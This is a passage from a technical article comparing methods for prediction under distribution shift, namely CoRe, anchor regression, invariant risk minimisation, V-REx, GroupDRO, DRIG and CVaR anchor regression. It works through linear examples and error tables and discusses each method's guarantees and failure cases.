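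With squared error, an overall variance penalty shrinks both coefficients by the same factor, so X₂ keeps four times the weight of X₁. A penalty that halves the coefficients raises the training error to 0.38, and the error after the reversal is still 1.60. CoRe with λ = 7 has lower error both in training and after the reversal. If the noise is Gaussian and the sign of the prediction decides the class, a model fitted with the overall penalty misclassifies 91% of examples after the reversal, whatever the penalty's strength. CoRe misclassifies 31% with λ = 7 and 16% as λ grows without bound.

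Overall variance penalties serve a different purpose. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, study the worst average loss over all reweightings of the training examples within a certain distance of equal weights. For bounded losses, they prove that this is close to

average loss + √(2ρ · variance of the loss / n),

where ρ sets the size of the ball and n is the number of examples. Minimising the worst case is also easier than penalising the variance directly, because the problem stays convex whenever the loss is. But the ball contains only reweightings of examples that the analyst already has, and it shrinks as n grows. It protects against an unlucky sample, and offers little against a lasting change in style.

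Another shortcut is to compute the variance within each class and ignore the objects. This no longer penalises the separation between classes, but it treats U and S alike. In the example, b₂ again stays at four times b₁. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried both shortcuts on photographs, and neither helped when the style shifted.

A feature can have the same distribution in every training environment, given the class, and still fail in a new one. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, construct a case with two measurements, x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α. The stable feature c determines the class, which is positive when c is at least 0. The value of α depends on the environment and is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 0 in the new one. They choose the distributions of c so that, within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training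 environments. Predicting "positive" when x₁ is at least 1.5 is then always right in training, but it finds only 25% of the positive examples in the new environment.

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c and classifies every example correctly. A method that requires a feature to have the same distribution within each class across environments would reject it, because the distribution of c differs between the two training environments. Comparing the same object in both environments gives the right answer, because its c does not change while its x₁ changes by 1.

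Mahajan and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment in which a simple feature is unreliable and a more complex one is stable. In the new environment, ordinary training was 57.6% accurate, and three methods that match distributions within classes were between 55.9% and 64.7% accurate. Matching examples with the same value of the stable feature raised accuracy to 77.8%. This result is a best case for object labels, because an analyst would not normally know that value.

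### Arbitrarily strong style shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove their theorem about strong shifts for logistic regression, a linear classifier with the score xᵀθ. They assume that:

- the image is a function of the core features plus W times the style features, where the q columns of the matrix W are linearly independent
- the style features vary in every direction among examples of the same object and class
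- with probability approaching 1, the number of repeated examples (all examples minus the number of groups) is at least q

Pooled training then has infinite loss with probability 1 under arbitrarily strong style shifts. The loss of CoRe with λ → ∞ converges to the lowest loss any θ can achieve under such shifts. The proof has four steps.

1. A style shift δ changes the score by θᵀWδ. Unless θᵀW is exactly zero, a large enough shift in the wrong direction makes the logistic loss as large as one likes.
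2. Pooled training gives θᵀW = 0 only if the style features happen to balance out exactly in the training data. This has probability zero.
3. Two pictures of the same object and class have identical core features, so they differ only by W times their difference in style. An infinite penalty forces their scores to be equal, which makes θ orthogonal to that difference.
4. Together, q independent differences cover every style direction, so θᵀW = 0. CoRe then picks the θ with the lowest training loss among those that ignore style, and with enough data this is the best one.

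The proof shows why a small fraction of repeated objects can be enough. If style has three linear dimensions, three suitable repeated examples identify them all, however many pixels the images have.

Infinite loss under infinite shifts does not show that pooled training would do badly under realistic ones. A model that relies only very slightly on brightness also has infinite loss under infinite shifts, but it would do well under any realistic shift.

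Step 3 also depends on the core features being exactly the same in both pictures. Random noise in every pixel would count as style with as many dimensions as there are pixels. Given enough pairs, the only θ whose predictions didn't depend on the noise would be zero. An infinite penalty is therefore too strong for real images, and CoRe needs a finite λ. CoRe also cannot learn that a style feature can change if it never varies within a group, as with image quality when each person always uses the same camera.

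*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates a theorem for the case where the class causes the features. If changing a nuisance variable, such as style, would not change a model's predictions, then those predictions are independent of the nuisance within each class. The error rate in each class therefore stays the same however the relation between class and nuisance changes, but the overall error can still change if one class becomes more common.

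*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves that such a predictor is the best choice for the worst case if the association between class and nuisance is purely spurious and every combination of the two can occur. It may not be the best choice if some features depend on the class and the nuisance together, because a fully invariant predictor leaves those features out even if they are useful in every environment. CoRe has a similar drawback, since it penalises anything that varies within an object, even if its link to the class would never change.

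### Small style shifts

For small shifts, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen relate a finite λ to a finite amount of protection. Their theorem covers nonlinear models and general losses, provided that the expected loss changes smoothly with the style features:

worst-case risk over 𝓕 = average loss + √ξ · C + O(max{ξ, ζ}).

C is the average standard deviation of the loss within groups, and ζ (zeta) is an upper bound on the variance of the style features within groups. With λ = √ξ, the variant of CoRe that penalises the standard deviation of the loss therefore minimises the worst-case risk to first order. Protecting against shifts of half a standard deviation requires λ = 0.5.

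The data can be used to measure how much a style shift could raise the loss, even though the analyst never observes the style features. A small shift changes the loss by roughly the size of the shift times the slope of the loss in that direction. Small style differences between pictures of the same object change the loss along the same slope, so the spread of the losses within a group of such pictures measures how much a shift of typical size could raise the loss.

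"First order" means that the theorem ignores terms that grow faster than √ξ. In the linear example, the exact worst-case risk of OLS is

0.167 + 0.157√ξ + 0.111ξ,

and a first-order result describes only the first two terms. The third overtakes the second once shifts exceed 1.41 standard deviations. The reversal of X₂ is a shift of four standard deviations (ξ = 16), for which the second term is 0.63 and the third is 1.78. For a shift of that size, the theorem gives no useful estimate of the risk.

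The stated remainder is of order max{ξ, ζ}, which is at least as large as the penalty term's order, √(ξζ), so the theorem as written does not show that the penalty is the main part of the increase. Tracking the errors in the proof more closely gives remainders of order ξζ and ζ√ξ, under slightly stronger smoothness assumptions. These are smaller than the penalty when both ζ and ξζ are small.

The proof has another gap. 𝓕 limits the average shift over all groups, but the proof applies the limit to each group separately when finding the worst shift. A shift can do more harm by concentrating on the most sensitive groups. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 2 within half of the groups and 0 within the others. C is then 1, but a shift confined to the sensitive half raises the average loss by about 1.41√ξ. The correct first-order penalty for 𝓕 is √ξ times the square root of the average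 within-group variance, which equals √ξ · C only if all groups are equally sensitive. The theorem holds as stated if ξ limits the shift in every group.

The theorem concerns exact expected values. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that a guarantee for finite samples would require both the average loss and the estimated penalty to converge uniformly over all the models under consideration. They regard this assumption as generally reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the type of model.

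### Choosing λ

An analyst who knew ξ could set λ to √ξ, but the size of future shifts is usually unknown. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest λ before the loss on validation data "increases considerably", and acknowledge that this choice is somewhat subjective. Since the validation data come from the training distribution, the rule amounts to setting a limit on the accuracy lost there and choosing the most protection against shifts within that limit.

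In the linear example, an analyst who accepts up to 10% more error than OLS on familiar data can set λ to about 0.86, which reduces the error after the reversal from 2.39 to 1.75. If the analyst lets the error on familiar data double, λ can rise to about 7, and the error after the reversal falls to about 0.8. This limit caps the added error if the distribution stays the same, but the analyst cannot infer from it how large a shift the model can withstand.

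Minimising the validation loss would not work either, because with plenty of data from the training distribution the minimum is at λ = 0. Methods with labelled environments have more options. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) describes a penalty with a similar trade-off and chooses its strength by cross-validation on data from two training environments. A user of anchor regression can hold out whole environments, but a CoRe user cannot because they have no environment labels.

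The user can compute the penalty on held-out groups for both the pooled model and the CoRe model. If the value is much larger for the pooled model, that model probably relies on style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen offer this only as a qualitative check, and it depends on their causal model being right.

### Repeated objects or labelled sources

Anchor regression can use fairly crude labels. According to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, an anchor can record which of several datasets an observation belongs to, whereas CoRe needs repeated observations of the same object. CoRe is also less natural for a continuous outcome such as blood lactate, because the analyst must first divide the outcome into bins.

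A table with one row per patient from ten hospitals therefore suits anchor regression, and a photo archive of unknown origin suits CoRe. Both methods can be used when patients in several hospitals have repeated visits, but they penalise different things. If each hospital uses its own recording software and patients never change hospital, only anchor regression can detect the software's effect, because that effect is the same at all of a patient's visits. If image brightness varies from visit to visit but has the same average in every hospital, only CoRe can detect it. CoRe may also penalise a laboratory value that changes between visits because the patient's condition has changed.

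When no objects repeat, the analyst can create copies. *Domain Generalization for Style-Debiased Object Detection via Label-Consistent Training across Multiple Styles* (2026) renders street scenes in up to 20 artificial styles and trains on groups of one original and three restyled versions with the same labels. It pulls each restyled version towards the original, while CoRe's variance penalty pulls all members of a group towards one another. Because the original is the reference, errors in one artificial version do not affect the others. However, artificial copies cover only the changes someone thought to simulate.

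Mahajan and colleagues instead try to learn which examples share an object. On two simple image datasets where the true matches were known, about half of the ten closest matches their method found for an example were correct. They also prove that different choices of the stable features can fit the same data equally well, even when the data include interventions on the environment. Knowing exactly which examples share an object is therefore not enough to identify the features that cause the class.

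## How the penalties differ mathematically from invariance methods

With a finite penalty, anchor regression and CoRe leave some instability in the model in return for lower error on familiar data. An invariance method is designed to remove the instability altogether. It searches for a predictor whose behaviour is the same in every training environment, on the assumption that it will stay the same in a new one. Researchers define "behaviour" differently, and their methods can return completely different predictors from the same data.

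### What has to match

Invariant causal prediction has the strictest requirement. Peters and colleagues assume that for some set of predictors, the same coefficients in every environment leave residuals that are independent of those predictors and have the same distribution across environments. Their method tests every possible set. In one of their examples, a gene's activity varies more in experiments that knock out other genes than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set fails. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passes. The direct causes of Y always meet the requirement if no environment intervenes on Y and there is no hidden confounder. Each additional predictor doubles the number of sets to test, so twenty predictors give more than a million.

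For images, sets of predictors are not much use, because no single pixel is a cause of anything interesting. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore split the model into a representation Φ, which turns the raw data into features, and a final predictor w, which uses those features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the problem

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in every environment e,

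where R_e is the average loss in environment e. Retraining w separately in each hospital must not improve it in any of them.

This is hard to solve because every constraint is an optimisation problem in its own right. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues use a version called IRMv1, which fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σ_e R_e(Φ) + β · Σ_e (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

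where β sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. A model whose predictions are uniformly 20% too large in one hospital has a nonzero derivative there.

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) requires only that the average losses R_e match across environments. Its objective is Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m). GroupDRO, or worst-group training, minimises the largest R_e. It does not require anything to match, but it is a useful comparison because it is the most obvious way to protect against bad environments.

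Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, match the gradient of the loss, which says how fast the loss changes as each coefficient changes. Their method is called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). It minimises

min_e R_e + γ · Σ_e ω_e (R_e − min_e R_e),

where the weights ω_e sum to 1. At γ = 1 this is the pooled loss, so DRIG is OLS. As γ goes to infinity, the weighted average of the gradients has to equal the gradient in the environment with the smallest loss. IRM wants a derivative to be zero in every environment, whereas DRIG accepts gradients that are not zero as long as they agree in this sense. This matters a great deal when there is a hidden confounder.

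### Environments that differ in their means

The mean-shift model is the small model from before, with X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise, and A equal to +1 or −1. V-REx, GroupDRO and DRIG all return OLS here (b = 5/3) because they depend only on the average losses, which are equal across environments for every b. The best line through the origin also has slope 5/3 in both environments, so IRM accepts OLS as invariant, and the shift is detectable only from the mean residuals.

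IRM's solution depends on whether the final predictor can have an intercept. If it can, the best slope is 2 in both environments, but the best intercept is −1 in one and +1 in the other, so no linear representation satisfies the constraint. Even a constant representation fails, because Y averages +1 in one environment and −1 in the other.

Invariant causal prediction rejects both possible sets of predictors. The empty set fails because the mean of Y changes between environments. The set containing X fails because the method requires the residual to be independent of X. The causal coefficient 1 leaves the residual 2H + noise, which has the same distribution in both environments but is correlated with X through H. These rejections correctly indicate that the method's assumptions do not hold, but the method gives no prediction.

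DRIG fails here because it measures shifts from a reference environment, and the two environments are equally far from zero in opposite directions. An analyst can create a reference by subtracting one environment's average X and Y from the data in both. For lines through the new origin, the two environments' losses differ by 4(b − 1)², and both DRIG and V-REx move the slope b towards 1 as their penalties grow.

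### Environments that differ in their variances

In the variance-shift model, the environments have the same means but different amounts of noise in the predictor:

- H = noise
- X = s · noise + H, with s² = 1 in one environment and 4 in the other
- Y = X + 2H + noise

All noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and the causal coefficient is again 1. The mean residual is zero for every b, so anchor regression gives the OLS solution at every γ. With equal-sized environments, X has a pooled variance of 3.5 and the OLS coefficient is 1 + 2/3.5, or about 1.57.

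The average loss in an environment is s²(b − 1)² + (3 − b)² + 1, so the losses differ by 3(b − 1)². They are equal only at the causal coefficient, b = 1, and a strong V-REx penalty pushes b toward it. As the penalty weight β increases, b approaches 1 slowly because the variance of the losses grows with the fourth power of the distance from 1. The coefficient is 1.33 at β = 10, 1.18 at β = 100 and 1.09 at β = 1,000.

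GroupDRO gives 1.4, the OLS coefficient in the environment with s² = 4, because that environment has the larger loss for every b except 1. The OLS coefficient in the other environment is 2. Because the two optima differ, the only coefficient that meets IRM's constraint is zero, which means ignoring X and predicting the same value for everyone. IRMv1 also has a local minimum near 1.45 when its penalty is very strong, so the result can depend on where the optimisation starts.

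The gradient of the loss at the causal coefficient, b = 1, is −4 in both environments. It is nonzero because H makes X correlated with the residual, and it is the same in both environments because this correlation is equally strong in each. The gradients agree at no other value of b. DRIG uses the agreement at b = 1, and its solution is b = 1 + 2/(2 + 1.5γ).

The table gives the coefficient from each method, with penalties taken to their limits.

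| Method | What it compares across environments | Mean-shift model | Variance-shift model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | nothing | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| Anchor regression | mean residuals | 1 | 1.57 |
| Invariant causal prediction | residual distributions | no set passes | no set passes |
| IRM (no intercept) | optimal final predictors | 1.67 | 0 |
| V-REx | average losses | 1.67 | 1 |
| GroupDRO | largest average loss | 1.67 | 1.40 |
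| DRIG | gradients of the loss | 1.67 | 1 |

The variance-shift model also shows how a method can extrapolate from losses alone. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduces V-REx as a simpler variant of minimax REx, which takes the worst case over weighted sums of the training losses and allows negative weights. A weight of 2 on the noisier environment and −1 on the less noisy one gives exactly the loss in an unobserved environment with s² = 7, where the best coefficient is 1.25. GroupDRO does not allow negative weights, so it cannot go beyond s² = 4.

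DRIG with γ = 4 gives the same 1.25. When there are two equally weighted environments and one always has the smaller loss, DRIG with γ ≥ 2 coincides with minimax REx, and γ = 2 is GroupDRO. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) thought the V-REx penalty lacked theoretical support. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, they replace the variance with its square root, which again gives the DRIG solutions in the variance-shift model. With more than two environments, DRIG and minimax REx differ because DRIG averages the excess losses while minimax REx uses the worst one.

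Under V-REx's own theorem for linear models, the coefficients must be the causal ones if the losses are equal across three distinct interventions on each predictor. Three are enough because, if a coefficient is wrong, the losses can be equal only at intervention values that solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. The theorem assumes that the analyst observes all causes of Y and that the noise in Y stays the same. With ten predictors it requires thirty interventions, and a dataset that wasn't designed for this purpose is unlikely to include that many.

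### When the outcome is noisier in one environment

Now change one thing in the variance-shift model. Let the noise in Y have variance 4 in the environment with s² = 1, and leave it at 1 in the other. The losses are now

- (b − 1)² + (3 − b)² + 4 where s² = 1
- 4(b − 1)² + (3 − b)² + 1 where s² = 4.

The two errors are 8 and 5 at the causal coefficient, and both are 6 at b = 2. A strong V-REx penalty therefore pushes b to 2, which is further from the causal coefficient than the OLS estimate is. GroupDRO also returns 2. If s² later rises to 9 while the outcome noise is 1, the error at b = 2 is 11, compared with 5.98 for OLS and 5 for the causal coefficient. OLS and anchor regression still return 1.57, because neither responds to a change in the outcome noise.

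*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this weakness, and V-REx did poorly in the paper's simulations when the noise differed between environments. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's loss may not fix the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the variance of Y as one possible baseline, but in this example it is 14 in both environments, so subtracting it leaves the difference between their losses unchanged. Londschien notes that a fixed baseline cannot remove noise whose contribution to the loss depends on b, as the noise in X does here.

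DRIG is also vulnerable. Its theory requires a reference environment that is no noisier than the others in any direction. Neither environment qualifies, because one has less noise in X and the other has less in Y. With the objective above, DRIG returns 2 for any γ of at least 2. Yang and colleagues write the same objective with a fixed reference environment instead of the minimum. If the reference is the environment where s² = 1, the extra outcome noise adds only a constant and DRIG moves towards 1 again, but the guarantee still does not apply.

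Arjovsky and colleagues have an example in which IRM does much better than its rivals. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. OLS on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. The only linear predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint are zero and the causal rule, which predicts Y by X₁ alone. IRM chooses the causal rule because its training loss is lower. Invariant causal prediction rejects the causal rule, because the residual variance changes from 10 to 20.

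With a strong penalty, V-REx predicts Y from X₂ alone, the opposite of what IRM does. That rule has a loss of 1 in both environments, while the causal rule has losses of 10 and 20. Which rule does better under a shift depends on what changes. If σ² alone rises to 1,000, predicting from X₂ still has a loss of 1, while the causal rule has a loss of 1,000. If instead the noise in X₂ rises from 1 to 100, predicting from X₂ has a loss of 100 and the causal rule is unaffected.

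V-REx and DRIG are designed for larger versions of the changes seen in training, where only σ² changed. IRM relies on the stronger assumption that, because the coefficient on X₂ is unstable, the equation for X₂ might change too, although it never did in training. IRM's hoped-for ability to handle new kinds of shift comes from this assumption.

### What DRIG guarantees

Shen and colleagues assume a linear structural causal model in which each environment e has its own noise vector ε_e, while the effects of the variables on one another stay the same. The entries of ε_e may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. Write S_e for the matrix E[ε_e ε_eᵀ]. The reference environment, numbered 0, must satisfy S_0 ⪯ S_e for every e. The guarantee is then that, for every b,

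The DRIG objective equals the maximum expected squared prediction error, E_v[(Y − Xb)²], over all noise vectors v with E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ · Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S_0).

The proof resembles the one for anchor regression. The residual is again a weighted sum wᵀε_e, so the average loss is wᵀS_e w, and the reference environment has the smallest loss for every b. Substituting these losses into the objective gives wᵀ(S_0 + γ · Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S_0))w. No noise vector in the set produces a larger average loss than this, and one whose second-moment matrix equals the bound produces exactly this loss.

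Anchor regression is the special case of DRIG in which the environments differ only in their means and the reference environment has a shift of zero. The residual variance is then the same in every environment, so the excess loss R_e − R_0 equals the squared mean residual and the DRIG objective becomes the anchor criterion. For example, if we add a third environment of equal size with A = 0 to the mean-shift model, both methods return b = 1 + 3/(3 + γ), or 1.375 at γ = 5.

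DRIG can protect against more shifts when the variances also change. The means of two environments differ along only one direction, but if the second environment also has extra noise in every direction, DRIG protects against shifts in all of them. Shen and colleagues give an example with a causal coefficient of 2, in which the second environment adds a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to X. Their formulas give a coefficient of 2.31 for OLS, 2.24 for anchor regression with γ = 5, and 2.12 for DRIG with γ = 5. Anchor regression stays further from 2 than DRIG because most of the shift is in the variance, and anchor regression amplifies only the part in the mean.

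As γ goes to infinity, DRIG chooses the coefficients with the lowest error in the reference environment among those that satisfy the gradient condition. These are the causal coefficients if the environments disturb every predictor in sufficiently different ways and don't disturb the outcome or the hidden variables. If they also disturb the outcome or the hidden variables, the limit can differ from the causal coefficients, but the guarantee for finite γ still holds.

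All this depends on having a reference environment. That is a natural assumption in a laboratory, where one set of cells is left undisturbed, but ten hospitals may not include one that is less disturbed than the rest in every respect. Shen and colleagues also prove the guarantee under a weaker condition, but this still requires the disturbances in some environments to be sufficiently stronger than in others.

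### The case against IRM

IRM has no comparable guarantee for shifts of limited size. Arjovsky and colleagues instead prove that a linear predictor that is invariant across enough training environments is invariant across all environments. The result requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of measured features and r is the rank of the representation. With ten features and a rank of five, at least eight environments are needed.

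In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. In their model, the class influences two kinds of features. The stable features have the same distribution given the class in every environment, while the d_e unstable features have class averages that depend on the environment. They prove that, for linear models with unlimited data, IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training environments.

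An example with two unstable features and two environments shows why. Suppose that in pictures of people with glasses, brightness averages 1 and contrast 3 in one environment, and brightness averages 3 and contrast 1 in the other. For people without glasses, the averages are the negatives of these. The sum of the two features then averages 4 with glasses and −4 without in both environments. If the noise is also the same, the best way to use the sum does not change between environments. A model that adds the sum to the stable features therefore passes IRM's test exactly, and it has a lower training loss than a model without the sum, so IRM selects it. This model goes wrong in a new environment where the averages for people with glasses are −1 and −3. A third training environment, with averages of 1 and 1, would have shown that the sum is unstable.

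An image can have thousands of unstable features, and few datasets have thousands of environments. CoRe similarly needs at least as many repeated examples as there are style dimensions, but a second photograph of the same person is much easier to get than data from another hospital. Anchor regression also learns at most one direction of shift per additional environment. But its theorem specifies which directions it covers, so its protection against those shifts does not depend on having seen every possible direction.

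For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is not invariant but has an IRM penalty close to zero. When there are many unstable features, almost all the data from an environment lie in a small region around that environment's averages. The predictor uses only stable features inside these regions and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features, and telling it apart from the right predictor would take exponentially many examples. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all the data fall outside the regions. If the link between the unstable features and the class is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

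Similar results hold for V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM. However, the nonlinear theorem shows only that the objective allows a bad predictor, not that training would find this one, which is pieced together in a rather contrived way. The linear theorem is more damaging because the bad predictor there is the solution to IRM's objective.

A separate objection concerns the gap between IRM and the version people use. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a problem with two binary features. One agrees with the class 90% of the time in every environment. The other agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. They compare ordinary training, full IRM and IRM with a linear final predictor, which is what IRMv1 approximates. The losses are half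 the average squared error:

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear final predictor | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Predicting 0 for every example | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version of IRM extrapolates worse than ordinary training. It requires only that rescaling all predictions by a common factor not improve them, which gives one equation per environment. Full IRM requires the average outcome to be equal in both environments for every value of the representation. A predictor can satisfy the single equation by being overconfident about some examples and underconfident about others. Even infinitely many training environments do not always solve this problem.

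The first three predictors in the table choose the same class for every example, so their accuracy is identical. The failure harms the confidence of the predictions, which matters for a risk score but not for a yes-or-no label. Kamath and colleagues also show that the linear version gives the right answer on the original two-feature problem that motivated IRM, so the failure depends on how strongly each feature predicts the class.

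### Replies and repairs

Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that a linear final predictor can fail to exclude non-invariant representations, and that they could not prove a nonlinear version of their theorem. They also call their linear theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof, since two environments are enough when there is effectively one unstable feature, such as a colour the researchers added.

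According to Kamath and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues argue that IRM can improve on ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, a flexible model can recognise the hospital from the patient's age and fit each one separately, which leaves little for the invariance condition to compare.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) changes the condition by proposing a "reciprocal twin" of IRM, and compares the two using different optimisation methods. In one regression task, ordinary training had a test loss of 1.37. IRMv1 had 1.00 with one optimisation method and 0.62 with another, while the twin had 0.54 and 0.46. The best possible reference predictor also had 0.46. At least in this task, part of IRMv1's poor performance came from the optimisation and part from the condition.

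More recent theory by Yang and colleagues doesn't require observed environments. They create artificial environments from data collected under one set of conditions by giving more weight to examples whose predicted values fall below various thresholds. Under their assumptions, the causal prediction function has the same average squared error in all these environments, because its errors are independent of its predictions. They penalise departures from this equality and prove that a finite penalty protects against certain reweightings of the predictors.

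The independence assumption fails in the mean-shift and variance-shift models, where H affects both the only predictor and the outcome. The method can handle a hidden confounder only if the confounder leaves the causal prediction independent of the noise in Y. It also needs a further condition to identify the causal function. When there are several environments, Yang and colleagues add their penalty to DRIG's to cover two kinds of shift. DRIG's penalty covers the shifts seen between environments, and the new one covers changes in the mix of cases within each environment.

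### When full invariance is worth its cost

The variance-shift model makes the trade-off easy to calculate, because only s² changes. The expected squared errors are:

| Coefficient | Training average | s² = 9 | s² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (OLS) | 3.86 | 5.98 | 11.20 |
| 1.40 (GroupDRO) | 3.96 | 5.00 | 7.56 |
| 1.21 (DRIG, γ = 5) | 4.31 | 4.60 | 5.31 |
| 1 (fully invariant) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
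| 0 (IRM) | 12.50 | 19.00 | 35.00 |

Full invariance raises error on familiar data by 30%, and DRIG with γ = 5 raises it by 12%. Partial protection is again the better choice for moderate shifts. DRIG has lower error than OLS once s² exceeds about 4.1, just above the largest training value, and lower error than the invariant predictor until s² reaches 18. Its worst-case guarantee covers s² up to 8.5.

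The case for full invariance is strongest when the shift has no natural limit. A hospital that plans to set a drug dose X itself can change it by any amount, and it also needs the causal coefficient to predict the dose's effect. A background colour associated with one class in the training photographs may be associated with the other class in new ones, and a model that relies on the colour only slightly less than before can still fail.

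Full invariance may also be unachievable if shifts affect the outcome or the hidden confounder. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the environments disturb both X and Y. The error of the causal coefficient rises with the size of the shift, and DRIG with γ = 5 does better. With too few environments, IRM can treat an unstable feature as stable, and with a hidden confounder it can end up predicting only a constant. Anchor regression avoids the constant prediction because it falls back on OLS when the mean residuals contain no information.

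An analyst who is unsure how large future shifts will be has reason to set γ too high rather than too low, provided that the shifts lie in the directions the method has learned. In the variance-shift model, raising γ from 5 to infinity adds at most 16% to the error on familiar data. If γ is too low, the error on shifted data has no upper limit, because the error of any coefficient other than 1 keeps growing with s².

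## Theory of rare shifts, unseen shifts and nonlinear models

Anchor regression protects against an ellipsoid of shifts, which can leave out a large shift that occurs in only a few environments. A large enough γ includes that shift, but it also enlarges the ellipsoid in every other direction. The model then loses accuracy on ordinary environments because it also guards against shifts that never occurred.

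### Rare, large shifts

Londschien replaces the average squared mean residual with its average over the worst fraction α of the environments. CVaR anchor regression minimises

(average residual variance within environments) + γ × CVaR_α(squared mean residual).

With ten equal hospitals and α = 0.2, the penalty is the average of the two largest squared mean residuals among the hospitals. The two hospitals that contribute can change with b, but the problem stays convex. At α = 1, the method is ordinary anchor regression.

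CVaR is also the largest weighted average one can get when no environment's weight may exceed 1/α times its share of the data. Each permitted weighting Q has its own average squared shift and therefore its own ellipsoid. Londschien proves that, for every b, the criterion equals the worst-case risk over the union of these ellipsoids:

C(α, γ) = union over Q of {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M · E_Q[AAᵀ] · Mᵀ}.

The proof applies the argument for ordinary anchor regression to each Q and then takes the maximum over Q. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the union is √γ times the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives (the smallest convex region that contains them all). At γ = 1, the union already covers every shift seen in training.

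Londschien's first example has two predictors and two hidden confounders:

- X₁ = δ₁ + H₁ + noise
- X₂ = δ₂ + H₂ + noise
- Y = H₁ + H₂ + noise

In 90% of the data the shift (δ₁, δ₂) is (±1, 0), and in the other 10% it is (0, ±3). The average squared shift is 0.9 in each direction, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The ellipsoid is therefore a circle of radius √(0.9γ), which reaches the rare shifts only at γ = 10. There it also covers shifts of size 3 in X₁, three times as large as any in training. At γ = 1, CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 already covers the rare shifts, and its set is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3).

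The noise in Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones, and all other noise has variance 1. The equations then give these expected squared errors:

| Method | b₁ | b₂ | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| GroupDRO | 0.34 | 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
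| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

Ordinary anchor regression has an error of at least 2.69 on the rare environments for every γ, because it shrinks both coefficients equally. The CVaR version mainly shrinks b₂, since only X₂ shifts far. GroupDRO hardly differs from OLS because the common environments are noisier, and their high error has little to do with shifts.

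CVaR anchor regression loses its advantage when the shifts follow a Gaussian or another elliptical distribution. The average squared shift then describes their shape completely, so CVaR anchor regression gives the same coefficients as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ, about 4.4 times as large for Gaussian shifts and α = 0.1. The CVaR estimate also varies more from sample to sample, so the ordinary version is the better choice for elliptical shifts.

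How much more it varies depends on the comparison. In an example with one Gaussian anchor, Londschien's formula implies that lowering α from 1 to 0.1 at γ = 1 raises the variance of the coefficient by 57%. But ordinary anchor regression with γ = 4.4 has almost the same variance, so nearly all of the increase comes from the stronger effective penalty. In simulations of three cases where the CVaR version should help, a smaller α lowered the error once there were at least 1,000 observations. With fewer, it sometimes raised the error in one of the three. (Londschien also applies the method to New York taxi trips, with pickup zones as environments.)

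### Unequal noise and small environments

Londschien proves that the anchor theorem holds if the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor, even if it is not independent of it. The proof splits each residual into a part that the anchor predicts linearly and a remainder, and uncorrelated noise falls entirely into the remainder. The variance of the noise can therefore differ between hospitals without affecting the split.

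The guarantee then applies to a new environment with the average noise of the training data, so it doesn't bound the error in every training environment. In the two-predictor example, the CVaR criterion is 3.35, but the error in the common environments is 3.45. Although their shift lies inside the protected set, their outcome noise is 2, above the average of 1.9.

Small environments cause a different problem. Even if a hospital's true mean residual is zero, the average of a few dozen residuals is not. The expected square of the estimated mean residual is

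(true mean residual)² + (residual variance) / n_e,

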